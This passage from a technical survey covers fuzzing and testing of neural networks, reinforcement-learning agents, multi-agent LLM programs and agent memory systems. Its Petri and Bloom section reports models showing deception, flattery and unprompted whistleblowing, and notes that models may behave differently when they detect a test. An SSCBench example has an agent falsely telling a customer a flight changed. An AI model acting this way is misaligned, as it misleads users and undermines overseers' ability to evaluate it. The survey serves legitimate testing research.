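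In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a larger scale. They took two standard algorithms for fooling neural networks and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across the neurons, which usually increases coverage. By varying the strength of this term, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. They checked whether suites with higher neuron coverage fooled the network more often.

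Eight networks, two algorithms and four thresholds gave 64 possible correlations. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. As the researchers increased the extra term, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that increasing coverage leads to fewer defects detected, which is a stronger claim than their data supports. The correlations average about −0.03, which suggests that coverage is almost unrelated to success in fooling the network and is therefore not much use for finding failures. The success rate falls partly because the algorithm must also spread activity across neurons, which leaves it less freedom to fool the network.

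Their coverage figures also depended heavily on the threshold. The unmodified images covered 86% of neurons on average at a threshold of 0, but only 1.2% at 0.75.

Another experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* shows how a tool can raise coverage without testing much. Images of the digit 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits. The researchers started with 30 images of each digit, all of which the network classified correctly, and changed them to increase coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the changed images as 8. The researchers also ran the published code of DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest, and found that many road photos had turned completely white but were still labeled with the original steering angle.

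They also object to neuron coverage on theoretical grounds. It makes most sense if each neuron detects its own feature, but many neurons respond to a mixture, such as cats, foxes and cars. Even if one neuron detected vehicles and another stop signs, a single photo with both would cover the two neurons. Coverage would then give the tester no reason to try a stop sign on an empty road.

### Replies and newer measures

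In 2023, Yuan and colleagues agreed that existing measures were flawed and proposed a new one, Neural Coverage (NLC). It measures how widely neurons' outputs vary across the tests and how they vary together, and it doesn't require testers to choose a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes the original tests.

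Yuan and colleagues ignored any input that lowers the NLC score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, it stays at 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times each and found differences of up to 10.42% between the highest and lowest scores. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. The last layer accounted for over 89% of the score in every network Kim and colleagues tested. They accept that NLC can still help steer a test generator.

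Kim and colleagues also argue that coverage shouldn't be expected to predict failures. In ordinary software, one input that crashes a program covers less code than a large test suite that passes, but the suite is still useful because its coverage shows what the tests have missed. This is a fair point about code, because the tester can look at the missed lines and write a test for them. It is harder to apply to neurons, because the tester usually doesn't know what an inactive neuron is for or whether any realistic input should activate it.

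Much recent work has the more modest aim of helping testers decide which inputs to check first. They often have many unlabelled inputs and can check only a few by hand, so they want to start with those the network probably gets wrong. *TopoMap* (2025) describes two main alternatives to neuron coverage, uncertainty and surprise. One common uncertainty score, DeepGini, is 1 − Σpᵢ², where the pᵢ are the probabilities the network gives to each label. If it gives "cat" and "fox" 50% each, the score is 0.5, and if it gives them 98% and 2%, the score is about 0.04. Surprise measures how far the network's internal activity is from its activity on the training data. TensorFuzz's distance is similar, but it is measured from earlier tests.

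*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), which uses 23 such methods as baselines, notes that earlier studies found coverage less effective. Uncertainty misses inputs that the network gets wrong with confidence, because it gives them low scores. Surprise may catch some of these, but it also gives a high score to a completely white road photo. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) adds a signal based on how much the network's response to an input varies between checkpoints saved during training.

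Fuzzers can use these signals too. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) describes a fuzzer for systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. In one example, it changes an image slightly so that the correct answer to a question is still "square", but the system answers "circle". It chooses which changed images to develop further by combining five signals, including uncertainty, novelty and closeness to the point where the answer would change. This beat random choice in all nine combinations of dataset and model, in one case by 12.68% to 1.13%. The comparison doesn't measure how much novelty, the signal closest to coverage, contributes to the result.

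Few of these methods are easy to use. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which practitioners complained about missing code and incompatible tools, and combines several of the measures in one program. Research on coverage continues with *FuzzInsight* (2026), which compares three coverage measures on older image classifiers such as LeNet and VGG-16.

### Varying prompts and scenarios

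Researchers have hardly explored neuron coverage for language models, according to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026). Testers who use a model through a company's service can't see its neurons, so they usually have to choose new inputs based on what the model writes.

A language model accepts almost any text, so it doesn't reject a random string at an early check the way an image parser rejects a malformed file. The hard part is producing a test that has a known right answer, or at least a test that could come up in real use. Random character changes mostly test how the model handles typing errors.

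A template gives more control. Suppose a shop allows refunds for 30 days. The tester writes "I bought a kettle 12 days ago and want my money back" and has a program vary the product and the number of days. The program can work out the right answer for each message and concentrate on days 30 and 31, where mistakes are most likely. The tester can then ask another language model to reword the message, translate it, make the customer sound angry or add irrelevant details. To catch rewordings that change the right answer, the tester can check that the number still appears, much as DeepHunter limits how far pixels may change.

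The tester scores the results by running each version several times and comparing failure rates between groups. If the shop's model wrongly grants 2% of late refund requests from polite customers and 9% from angry ones, and there are enough runs to rule out chance, tone is probably affecting its decisions.

Templates work less well for testing behaviour such as deception or flattery, which may appear only in a particular situation or after a long conversation. To find such behaviour, the tester has to vary the whole scenario, including the model's role, the documents it is given, the tools it can use and the people it talks to. The tester also needs a judge, usually another language model, because no simple rule can detect deception.

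### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. The name stands for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions. A test proceeds as follows:

1. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, for example that the model works for a company and comes across evidence of fraud. Petri calls this description a seed.
2. A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a test. It writes the target's instructions, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target uses.
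3. The auditor reads each reply and decides what to try next. In Petri, it can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and continue differently.
4. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for traits such as deception, flattery and power-seeking, as AlternativeTo's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool* (2025) describes.
5. Researchers read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

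Rolling back works well because the weights are fixed and the target carries only the conversation so far from one turn to the next. Restoring the earlier text therefore returns the target to its earlier state, though its replies may still differ because of random sampling.

Petri's first release came with 111 seeds. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Anthropic ran it on 14 leading models and found problems including deception and whistleblowing, in which a model reports its employer's apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative. Some models reported even harmless acts, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean. The clean-water case works as a metamorphic test, because replacing toxic waste with clean water should change the model's decision. If it doesn't, the model may be reacting to the style of the story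 instead of the harm.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added 70 scenarios and tried to make the tests more realistic, since a model that detects a test may behave differently. Petri 3.0 followed in May, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the new version separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

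Petri is meant to explore many kinds of behaviour. Anthropic's Bloom, from December 2025, measures how often and how strongly a model shows one behaviour. The researcher describes the behaviour and may add example conversations. One model then analyses the description, a second invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, a third runs them on the target, and a judge scores the conversations. Bloom writes new scenarios each time, so a researcher has to keep the same seed file and settings to repeat a result. Anthropic used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, with 100 scenarios for each.

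To check the judge, Anthropic's researchers scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge and the humans ranked the conversations in the same order. With only 40 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1's correlation is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. A judge could also be consistently too strict without lowering its rank correlation. If it scored every conversation two points too high, the order would stay the same, but it would flag too many as failures.

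Anthropic also tested the whole system on models it had instructed to show certain quirks. For nine out of ten quirks, Bloom's scores separated the instructed model from the normal one. In the tenth case, a manual check suggested that the normal model had the quirk too. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect strong, deliberate quirks, but not that it can detect behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations.

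### How close these audits are to fuzzing

Petri's loop is much like a greybox fuzzer's. It starts from seeds, varies them automatically, uses the target's responses to choose the next test, and saves the failures for a person to examine. Rolling back a conversation and trying another reply closely resembles mutating a saved input.

AFL records which parts of a program it has reached. Petri has no equivalent for a model's behaviour, so its auditor can judge whether a conversation is getting closer to deception, but not how many other ways of eliciting deception it has missed. Researchers can count the scenarios and topics they test, but this measures the range of the tests, not how much of the model's behaviour they cover.

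The number of tests is also far smaller. AFL can run tens of millions of inputs in half a day, while Petri started with 111 scenarios. If a model passed 111 scenarios sampled at random from real use, once each, the 3/n rule would only give an upper bound of 2.7% on its failure rate. Researchers chose Petri's scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the failure rate on them doesn't carry over to ordinary users. That rate can also change if the researchers switch to a different auditor. The scores are more useful for comparing models that have faced the same auditor, scenarios and judge.

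The stray characters on Miller's phone line exposed bugs partly because no programmer would have typed them. An auditor, by contrast, writes situations that make sense to a language model. This makes its tests realistic, but it may overlook the same odd cases as the model it is testing, especially if one company trained both on similar data. Using auditors from several companies, or choosing some details of each scenario at random, would make the inputs a little less predictable.

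## Fuzzing agents that act over many steps

A self-driving car makes several decisions a second, and each one changes what the car sees next. One test is therefore a whole episode, such as a short drive, rather than the single answer that is enough to test an image classifier. The fuzzer varies the scene at the start of the episode. In the driving simulator CARLA, a scene can be a list of 66 numbers that set the route, the weather, and the positions of the car and surrounding traffic.

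Researchers usually describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function adds points, for example for progress along the route, and subtracts them for collisions. The agent's rule for choosing actions, called its policy, is often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

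### Wrong decisions and failed episodes

A single wrong decision usually does no harm. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) ran a driving policy in CARLA 1,000 times, for ten seconds (100 frames) each, and forced the steering hard left or hard right in some frames. When they forced it in one frame, the policy corrected the error and no run ended in a collision. With ten frames, 2.3% of runs ended in a collision, and with 50 frames, 11.5%. An oracle that flags every odd steering decision, as DeepXplore's does when networks disagree, would therefore raise many false alarms.

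Pang and colleagues judge an episode by its outcome. Researchers call a bad outcome a "crash" even if the software keeps running. In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), for example, a walking robot crashes when it falls over. This oracle is simple, but it doesn't show which decision caused the fall, because the robot may have been slightly off balance for a hundred steps.

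Episodes are also slow to run. AFL can run tens of millions of inputs in 12 hours. In the same time, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran only about 2,400 short random episodes in CARLA for *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each scenario in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes, so one simulator could run only 55 in 12 hours. Even if all 55 passed, a tester using the 3/n rule could conclude only that the failure rate was below about 5.5%.

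Results in CARLA can also vary when a test is repeated. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation between tests with the same starting conditions. One reason is that other cars choose at random which way to turn at junctions, so a car that caused a collision in one run may take a different road in the next. Valle and colleagues cite a study of driving simulators in which up to 74% of the tests were flaky in some configurations.

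### How MDPFuzz works

MDPFuzz, the fuzzer that Pang and colleagues built, needs no access to the policy's weights. It observes only the states and the rewards, and it changes only the starting scene. Changing a frame in the middle could make a truck appear from nowhere, and a crash into that truck would say little about real driving. It works as follows:

1. It generates random starting scenes for two hours, runs an episode from each, and puts the scenes in its corpus.
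2. It estimates how sensitive the policy is to changes in each scene. To do this, it runs a second episode from a slightly altered copy and divides the difference in total reward by the size of the alteration. If moving a car by half a metre lowers the total reward from 100 to 80, the sensitivity is 20/0.5 = 40.
3. It picks a seed at random, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. It picks a seed with a sensitivity of 40 four times as often as one with 10.
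4. It adds a little random noise to the scene, for example by shifting the vehicles, and checks that the result is still valid.
5. It runs an episode from the new scene and saves the scene if the episode ends in a crash.
6. If there was no crash, it adds the scene to the corpus if the total reward was lower than the original seed's, or if the sequence of states was unusual.

MDPFuzz uses the reward to detect near misses. A car that brakes hard and barely avoids a collision may get a lower reward, so MDPFuzz keeps the scene and mutates it further, much as AFL keeps `ball` on the way to `bad!`.

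The rule about unusual sequences takes the place of code coverage. MDPFuzz calculates a density for the whole sequence:

p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

Here p(s₀) measures how common the first state was in earlier episodes, and each fraction measures how often the state at step t led to the one at step t + 1. MDPFuzz can treat the steps separately because the next state doesn't depend on anything before the current one. It estimates the densities with two Gaussian mixture models, which are sums of bell curves, and updates the models when it finds a new sequence.

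In an example from Pang and colleagues, a sequence has a density of 0.008, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so MDPFuzz keeps the scene. After the update, the density of the same sequence is 0.048, so similar episodes no longer count as new. Calculating the density takes a quarter of a second, whereas comparing a sequence with 1,000 earlier ones takes almost a minute.

In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found an average of 162 crashes for a CARLA policy that had won a driving competition, 136 for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, and 124 for a walking robot. It found far fewer when Pang and colleagues switched off the density rule. On ACAS Xu, the version without the rule found almost no new crashes after the first four hours and soon ran out of seeds, while the full version found 37 more in the remaining eight hours.

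### The replication

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the code behind these results. In a game where three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the code didn't copy the starting scenes before running them, so each episode overwrote its own seed. The corpus filled with scenes from the end of an episode, and tests that started from them were probably very short. For the walking robot, about one mutation in five changed nothing.

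The code also included a version without the density rule for only one of the four tasks. That version still spent much of its running time calculating every density, without using the results. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that Pang and colleagues ran their original comparison this way.

With the bugs fixed, the version without the density rule found more failures on three of the four tasks, all except CARLA. On those three, it ran as many tests in less than six hours as the full version ran in 12. To check whether the density rule was useful but too slow, Mazouni and Gotlieb rewrote both versions from scratch, added three tasks, and gave each version 5,000 tests instead of a fixed time. The version without the rule still found at least as many failures on all seven tasks, including 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA, so speed can't explain the difference. Changing the rule's settings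 didn't reverse the result.

Mazouni and Gotlieb noticed that most densities were close to either zero or infinity, probably because the formula multiplies a hundred or more fractions. If each of a hundred fractions is 0.9, the result is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is about 14,000. A measure that varies this much can't be very good for distinguishing a slightly unusual episode from a very unusual one.

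The rest of MDPFuzz fared better. Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. The exception was a simulated moon landing, where the policy failed from only about 0.5% of starting conditions. Those conditions were clustered, so mutating promising seeds should have helped, but MDPFuzz did no better than random testing.

### Five fuzzers and random testing

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five fuzzers, including a version of MDPFuzz updated after the replication. The other four are designed to find more varied crashes. CureFuzz prioritizes scenes that are unfamiliar to a neural network it trains during testing. G-Model generates scenes with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. SeqDivFuzz stops an episode early if it resembles earlier ones.

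Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* that testers learn little from many similar car crashes. QDFuzz builds on this idea by sorting scenes by how the policy behaves in them. For a walking robot, it could use a grid with speed on one axis and posture on the other. Each cell keeps only the scene with the lowest reward, so a fast fall forward doesn't replace a slow fall backward.

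Kang and colleagues used three tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot must cross rough ground for 300 steps without falling. In CARLA, a car must reach its destination within 200 steps without a collision. The policies were fairly robust, failing in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random scenes respectively. Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated every campaign five times.

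A fuzzer can easily create scenes that no policy could survive. To discard these, Kang and colleagues ran a second, independently trained policy on each scene and counted a crash only if the second policy succeeded, which showed that the scene was survivable. They chose very reliable policies for this check, with failure rates of 0%, 0% and 2.5% in random scenes. But like other differential tests, this one misses weaknesses that both policies share. And because CARLA is partly random, the second policy may sometimes have succeeded only because it had better luck.

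Mazouni and colleagues describe a method that needs no second policy. The tester makes the scene easier, for example by removing an obstacle. If the policy succeeds in the original scene but fails in the easier one, it has a bug.

The table shows the average results for the two harder tasks. "Kinds" is the number of groups Kang and colleagues got when they sorted the crashes by how similar the agent's movements were.

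| Method | Walker: tests | Crashes | Kinds | CARLA: tests | Crashes | Kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 15.8 | 2,377 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 13.0 | 1,909 | 291 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2,217 | 140 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2,380 | 188 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 2.0 | 2,067 | 77 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 16.4 | 2,175 | 195 | 4.2 |

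On MountainCar, MDPFuzz found 5,861 crashes, random testing 5,731 and QDFuzz 5,455, while the other three found between 1,045 and 1,210.

Much of this is due to throughput, the number of tests a method can run in the time available. On BipedalWalker, 1.3% of SeqDivFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 1.8% for random testing, but random testing ran 60 times as many tests. SeqDivFuzz spends a lot of time on calculations between tests. Like CureFuzz, it discards seeds quickly, and both ran out of seeds on BipedalWalker and MountainCar long before the 12 hours ended. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker in every run. It started with 1,000 seeds, so it may have discarded each one after its first crash.

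Kang and colleagues also credit MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed. Speed explains its lead over the slower fuzzers, but random testing was faster than MDPFuzz on all three tasks. MDPFuzz found more crashes than random testing because a larger share of its tests crashed, 3.3% against 1.8% on BipedalWalker and 15.2% against 6.6% in CARLA. In CARLA, the simulation takes so long that every method ran roughly 2,000 tests, so the choice of scenes mattered more.

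MDPFuzz's results in CARLA varied a lot between runs. It found an average of 291 crashes over five runs, with a standard deviation of about 160, compared with seven for random testing. A rough 95% confidence interval for MDPFuzz's average goes from about 90 to 490, which includes random testing's average of 157. MDPFuzz's lead in CARLA could therefore be due to chance, although its lead is statistically significant in the study's overall analysis.

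### Many crashes of the same kind

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting seed or the agent's path differs. By this rule, moving a car by a few centimetres can produce a new "unique" crash, so the same fault can be counted many times, much as in AFL's crash counts.

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but only two kinds. Two is probably the minimum, because the statistic Kang and colleagues used to choose the number of groups can't be calculated for a single group. MDPFuzz picks sensitive seeds more often, keeps mutated scenes that lower the reward, and makes only small changes, so it tends to return to weak spots it has already found. Random testing doesn't use earlier results, and its 157 crashes fell into about six kinds. The difference was much smaller on BipedalWalker, where MDPFuzz found 13 kinds and random testing about 16.

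Varied starting scenes don't guarantee varied crashes either. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from an average of eight groups of starting scenes, more than for any other method, but the robot fell in only two ways. The study's text describes the eight as kinds of crash, but its table lists them as groups of scenes. The seeds that led to crashes differed almost entirely from method to method, so Kang and colleagues recommend combining several methods.

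The policies were frozen throughout each campaign, so the last test ran against the same policy as the first. This would not be true of an agent that kept learning or stored a memory of earlier episodes.

After the campaigns, Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on the crashes from each method and fuzzed it again. Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes reduced the number that QDFuzz found by 41.5%, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more crashes than before, and the failure rate in random scenes rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. A developer who checked the repair only with QDFuzz would have thought it a success. SeqDivFuzz supplied only 85 crashes for this experiment, but only retraining on those crashes reduced the number found by all six methods.

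### Faults in the middle of an episode

Language-model agents also work in episodes, made up of messages and tool calls. Testers can interfere partway through an episode more realistically than they can during a drive, because real tools sometimes return wrong information. But the agent's own choices then affect what the test measures.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent changing a reservation. The tester blocks the change but has the tool report success. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then looks up the reservation. In another, it looks up the reservation first, sees that nothing has changed, and still tells the customer that the flight has changed. The fault and the false statement are the same in both runs, but the agent ignored evidence only in the second.

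He and colleagues ran 1,191 tests with faults like this. In 44, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it at some point, but in only 17 of those had it seen the evidence before first using the information. Failing to check the information can be a fault too, but it needs a different fix from ignoring evidence, so a single failure rate for all the runs doesn't help the developer much.

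### FLARE and groups of agents

Some programs divide a job among several language-model agents. ShortsMaker, for example, makes short videos with agents acting as script writer, voice actor, graphic designer and director. The director is supposed to assemble the video and then end the session. But the program doesn't let any agent take two turns in a row, so the director can't end the session after assembling the video, and the agents get stuck in a loop. The program doesn't crash, and a test of each agent on its own could easily miss the problem.

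*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer for such programs. FLARE first has a language model read the program's source code, including the instructions to the agents, and write a specification of each agent's tasks, the tools it should use, which agents depend on which others, and when the session should end. Hui and colleagues checked the specifications for 16 programs by hand and found errors in three of the 64 parts.

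The model also lists everything the agents might do, including their normal tasks and some kinds of misbehaviour, such as carrying on after the work is finished. FLARE calls this list the behaviour space and uses it to measure coverage in two ways. One measure is the share of listed behaviours that the agents have shown. The other is the share of permitted orders in which the agents have acted. ShortsMaker permits only one order. If its agents could choose, there would be two, because the voice actor and the graphic designer could swap places. A language model reads the log of each run to identify what the run covered.

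Each seed consists of a task, the settings of the agents' language models, and the agents' starting order. FLARE mutates a seed by changing one agent's temperature, giving that agent a different language model, or rearranging the agents if the program allows it. It doesn't mutate the task, because the specification might not apply to a changed task. If a test increases coverage, FLARE uses that seed and that type of mutation more often. Afterwards, one model compares a shortened log with the specification and reports violations, and a second model checks the reports.

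Changing an agent's model changes the fuzzing target. A failure that occurs only with the new model may never affect the program's users, but finding it would help a developer who is considering the switch.

FLARE found 61 failures in the 16 programs, and only five were crashes. In 25 cases an agent did its task wrongly. For example, one agent was told to analyse property in Rome but used data for Milan. Another 16 failures involved tools, 11 involved sessions that ended too early or did not end when they should have, and in four an agent acted out of turn.

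Hui and colleagues also ran three existing fuzzers. PythonFuzz and Frelatage, which are designed for ordinary Python code, found two and four crashes respectively. LLM-Fuzzer, which rewrites prompts, found six. None of them reported any other type of failure, but they had an oracle only for crashes, so the comparison doesn't show that FLARE's inputs were better. LLM-Fuzzer's tests covered 90.1% of the listed behaviours, almost as many as FLARE's 91.4%. FLARE's lead was clearer for the orders of action, where it covered 96.9% and the best of the others covered 87.4%. FLARE tests what the agents do, whereas Long and colleagues looked for bugs in the code of agent libraries.

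FLARE measures coverage against a language model's list of behaviours. If the model leaves a behaviour off the list, coverage can reach 100% without any test of that behaviour. AFL can't miss a branch in this way because it gets its branches from the compiler.

The failure count depends on the model too. When Hui and colleagues switched FLARE from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 3 Pro, the number of non-crash failures it reported rose from 56 to 67, even though both kinds of behaviour coverage fell. They attribute the increase to Gemini's better reasoning. That may be right, but they don't give a false-alarm rate for either model, so some of the extra failures could be mistakes by the judge.

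## Testing systems whose memory changes with use

If an agent keeps notes between conversations, a question that exposed a failure may not expose it again, because the notes have changed. A failure in the ten-thousandth test could be due to notes left by any of the previous 9,999 tests, or by several of them together.

Network servers pose the same difficulties, and people have been fuzzing them for much longer.

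### Message sequences and snapshots

An FTP server, which stores files and sends them on request, obeys most commands only after the client has logged in. In an example from *AFLNET* (Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2020), the client sends a user name, a password, and then `MKD demo`, which creates a directory called "demo". The server answers each message with a code, and its answer to `MKD demo` is 257, for "directory created". If the password is wrong, the same command gets the code 530, for "not logged in".

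AFLNet, an extension of AFL, uses whole sequences of messages from recorded traffic as seeds. It treats each reply code as a state of the server and builds up a map of the states and the transitions between them. To test a particular state, it picks a sequence that reaches that state and leaves the messages up to that point unchanged. It mutates the next messages, then sends the remaining ones unchanged, because the effect of a mutation may only show up in later replies. It keeps the new sequence if the server ran new code or went through a new state or transition.

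On the media server Live555, AFLNet found a shortcut from the initial state to the playing state that isn't in the protocol's specification. It developed the sequence that took this shortcut further and found a critical vulnerability.

Counting states is less useful if the fuzzer can already measure code coverage. Meng, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *AFLNet Five Years Later*, ran AFLNet on 12 servers with and without state feedback, ten times each for 24 hours. With the feedback, it reached about 36 times more states on average, but branch coverage rose by only 0.01%. Two servers account for nearly all of the average increase in states, and the median increase was about 80%. When the fuzzer had no access to code coverage, state feedback clearly increased the amount of code it reached on six of the 12 servers. Someone who tests an agent through a company's service is in a similar position,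 since they can see the replies but not the code.

AFLNet restarts the server after every sequence. *SnapFuzz* (2022) explains that files from one test can survive the restart and affect the next, so the tester has to write a clean-up script. AFLNet also has to wait for the server between messages. According to Meng and colleagues, it runs only about 20 sequences a second.

*Nyx-Net* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2021) instead runs the server in a virtual machine and saves a snapshot of the whole machine just before the first message arrives. After each test, it restores the parts of memory and disk that changed, so nobody has to write a clean-up script. It can also save a second snapshot partway through a sequence. For example, to mutate the last 20 of 120 messages, it sends the first 100 once, saves the state, and runs as many as a few hundred tests from that point. On one FTP server,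 Nyx-Net ran about 2,000 tests a second, compared with six for AFLNet. Most of the gain came from skipping the server's start-up and avoiding real network connections, because the second snapshot helps less when sequences are short.

Resetting a program between tests can also hide a bug. On DCMTK, a program that exchanges medical images, AFLNet's tests corrupted more and more memory until the program crashed. Nyx-Net erased the damage after each test, so without AddressSanitizer it found the crash in only some runs. With AddressSanitizer, which detects the first illegal access, it found the bug within ten seconds. Resetting is therefore safest if the oracle can detect small amounts of damage. Nobody has an equivalent of AddressSanitizer for an agent's notes, so a tester should also run some long sequences of tests without resets.

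Stateful fuzzing is less mature than ordinary fuzzing. *Is Stateful Fuzzing Really Challenging?* (2024) concludes that most stateful fuzzers suit only particular systems, and all four fuzzing engines that OSS-Fuzz supports still treat each input separately.

### How U-Fuzz tests an agent's memory

U-Fuzz, the fuzzer from *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, applies the snapshot idea to agents. It looks for cases where the stored information is correct but the agent uses it incorrectly. Most memory systems give the language model the few stored records that best match a query, so slightly different wording can change which records the model receives.

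Suppose that an agent's memory contains the record "Emma lives in Chicago". U-Fuzz would test it as follows:

1. It saves a checkpoint of the memory after the agent has built it up through ordinary conversations.
2. It combines the checkpoint with a query, such as "Where does Emma live?", to form a seed. From the conversation history, it works out the right answer and which records support it, and stores this separately from the search.
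3. It changes either the query or the memory. Here it keeps the query and tells a copy of the system, "Emma now lives in Seattle."
4. It checks that the change took effect, using the memory's contents or its log.
5. It runs the original and the changed version on separate copies, so that neither can affect the other.
6. It compares the results with what should have happened. The original should retrieve Chicago. The changed version may also retrieve Chicago as part of Emma's history, but Seattle must rank higher. If Chicago ranks higher, or Seattle is missing, U-Fuzz records a failure.
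7. It adds the changed version to the corpus if it retrieved a record that no earlier test had reached in that round, or produced a new ranking.

Changing only one thing makes a failure easier to interpret. If U-Fuzz had also changed the question to "Where does Emma work?", a wrong answer could have been due to the new question or the new record. The fuzzer can still reach combinations of changes, because it can change a version again in a later round if that version enters the corpus.

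U-Fuzz can make six types of change. It can reword the query, ask about a different person or fact in memory, or ask about something the memory doesn't contain, in which case the agent should not give a factual answer. It can also update a record, delete one, or add something irrelevant, such as "Bob prefers skiing", which shouldn't affect the answer about Emma. Its unanswerable questions are only about invented or private subjects, because the language model might otherwise have learned the answer in training.

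Step 7 doesn't depend on whether the test failed. A fuzzer that prioritised failures could keep testing variations of the first one it found, much as MDPFuzz kept finding the same kinds of crash in CARLA. U-Fuzz prioritises the versions it keeps by how new their behaviour is. If a query retrieves five records and two of them are new, it scores 2/5 for coverage. If the records' ranking is also new, it scores 1 for novelty, and its priority is the average, 0.7. For reworded queries, U-Fuzz also averages in a third score for how much the ranking changed although the meaning stayed the same.

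The number of possible queries is unlimited, so U-Fuzz can't measure what share of them it has tried. Instead, it lists every change it could make to the seeds in its corpus and counts how many it has tried. If the list for Emma's query has five changes and U-Fuzz has tried four, the coverage is 80%. Full coverage means only that U-Fuzz has tried each listed change at least once.

### What U-Fuzz found

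The table shows the average number of distinct failures in 8,000 runs on LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations with questions about them. The columns are four memory systems for agents.

| Method | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 12.7 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Language model picks likely failures | 23.3 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 25.3 |
| Coverage guidance | 27.7 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
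| U-Fuzz, query changes only | 33.0 | 57.0 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
| U-Fuzz, memory changes only | 27.0 | 48.3 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| U-Fuzz, both | 45.3 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 53.7 |

The coverage-guided fuzzer kept only tests that retrieved new records. On Graphiti, it retrieved 47% of the records and U-Fuzz retrieved 46%, but U-Fuzz found twice as many failures. Retrieving a record once doesn't show that the agent will still retrieve it after a rewording or an update, just as running a line of code once doesn't show that the line is correct.

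Query changes worked better than memory changes on three of the systems. Graphiti was the exception, probably because it stores facts as a network, and an update or deletion can alter the links it follows later. Query changes also found failures faster at first, since they can reuse an existing checkpoint, but they stopped finding new failures sooner. For the same number of runs, using both types found more failures than using either alone. The same was true on a second set of conversations, with 4,000 runs.

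These counts include some failures that a user would never notice. U-Fuzz counts a failure when Chicago ranks above Seattle, even if the language model reads both records and correctly answers "Seattle". A developer would probably still want to know, because a different model might choose the first record.

In another experiment, U-Fuzz had access only to the agent's final answers, as it would with most commercial services. It kept a test if the answer differed enough from earlier ones. In 2,000 runs each on Mem0 and Graphiti, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language models, U-Fuzz still found more failures than random mutation or an unguided language model. But it could no longer distinguish cases where the system had retrieved the wrong record from cases where the model had misread the right one.

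*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* covers only four memory systems and six types of change, and its results are averages of three campaigns. It warns that the failures may differ with another model or configuration. The published U-Fuzz algorithm runs each pair only once. A language model's answer can vary from run to run, so a tester should repeat a pair before concluding that the change caused a different answer.

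### Documents that change

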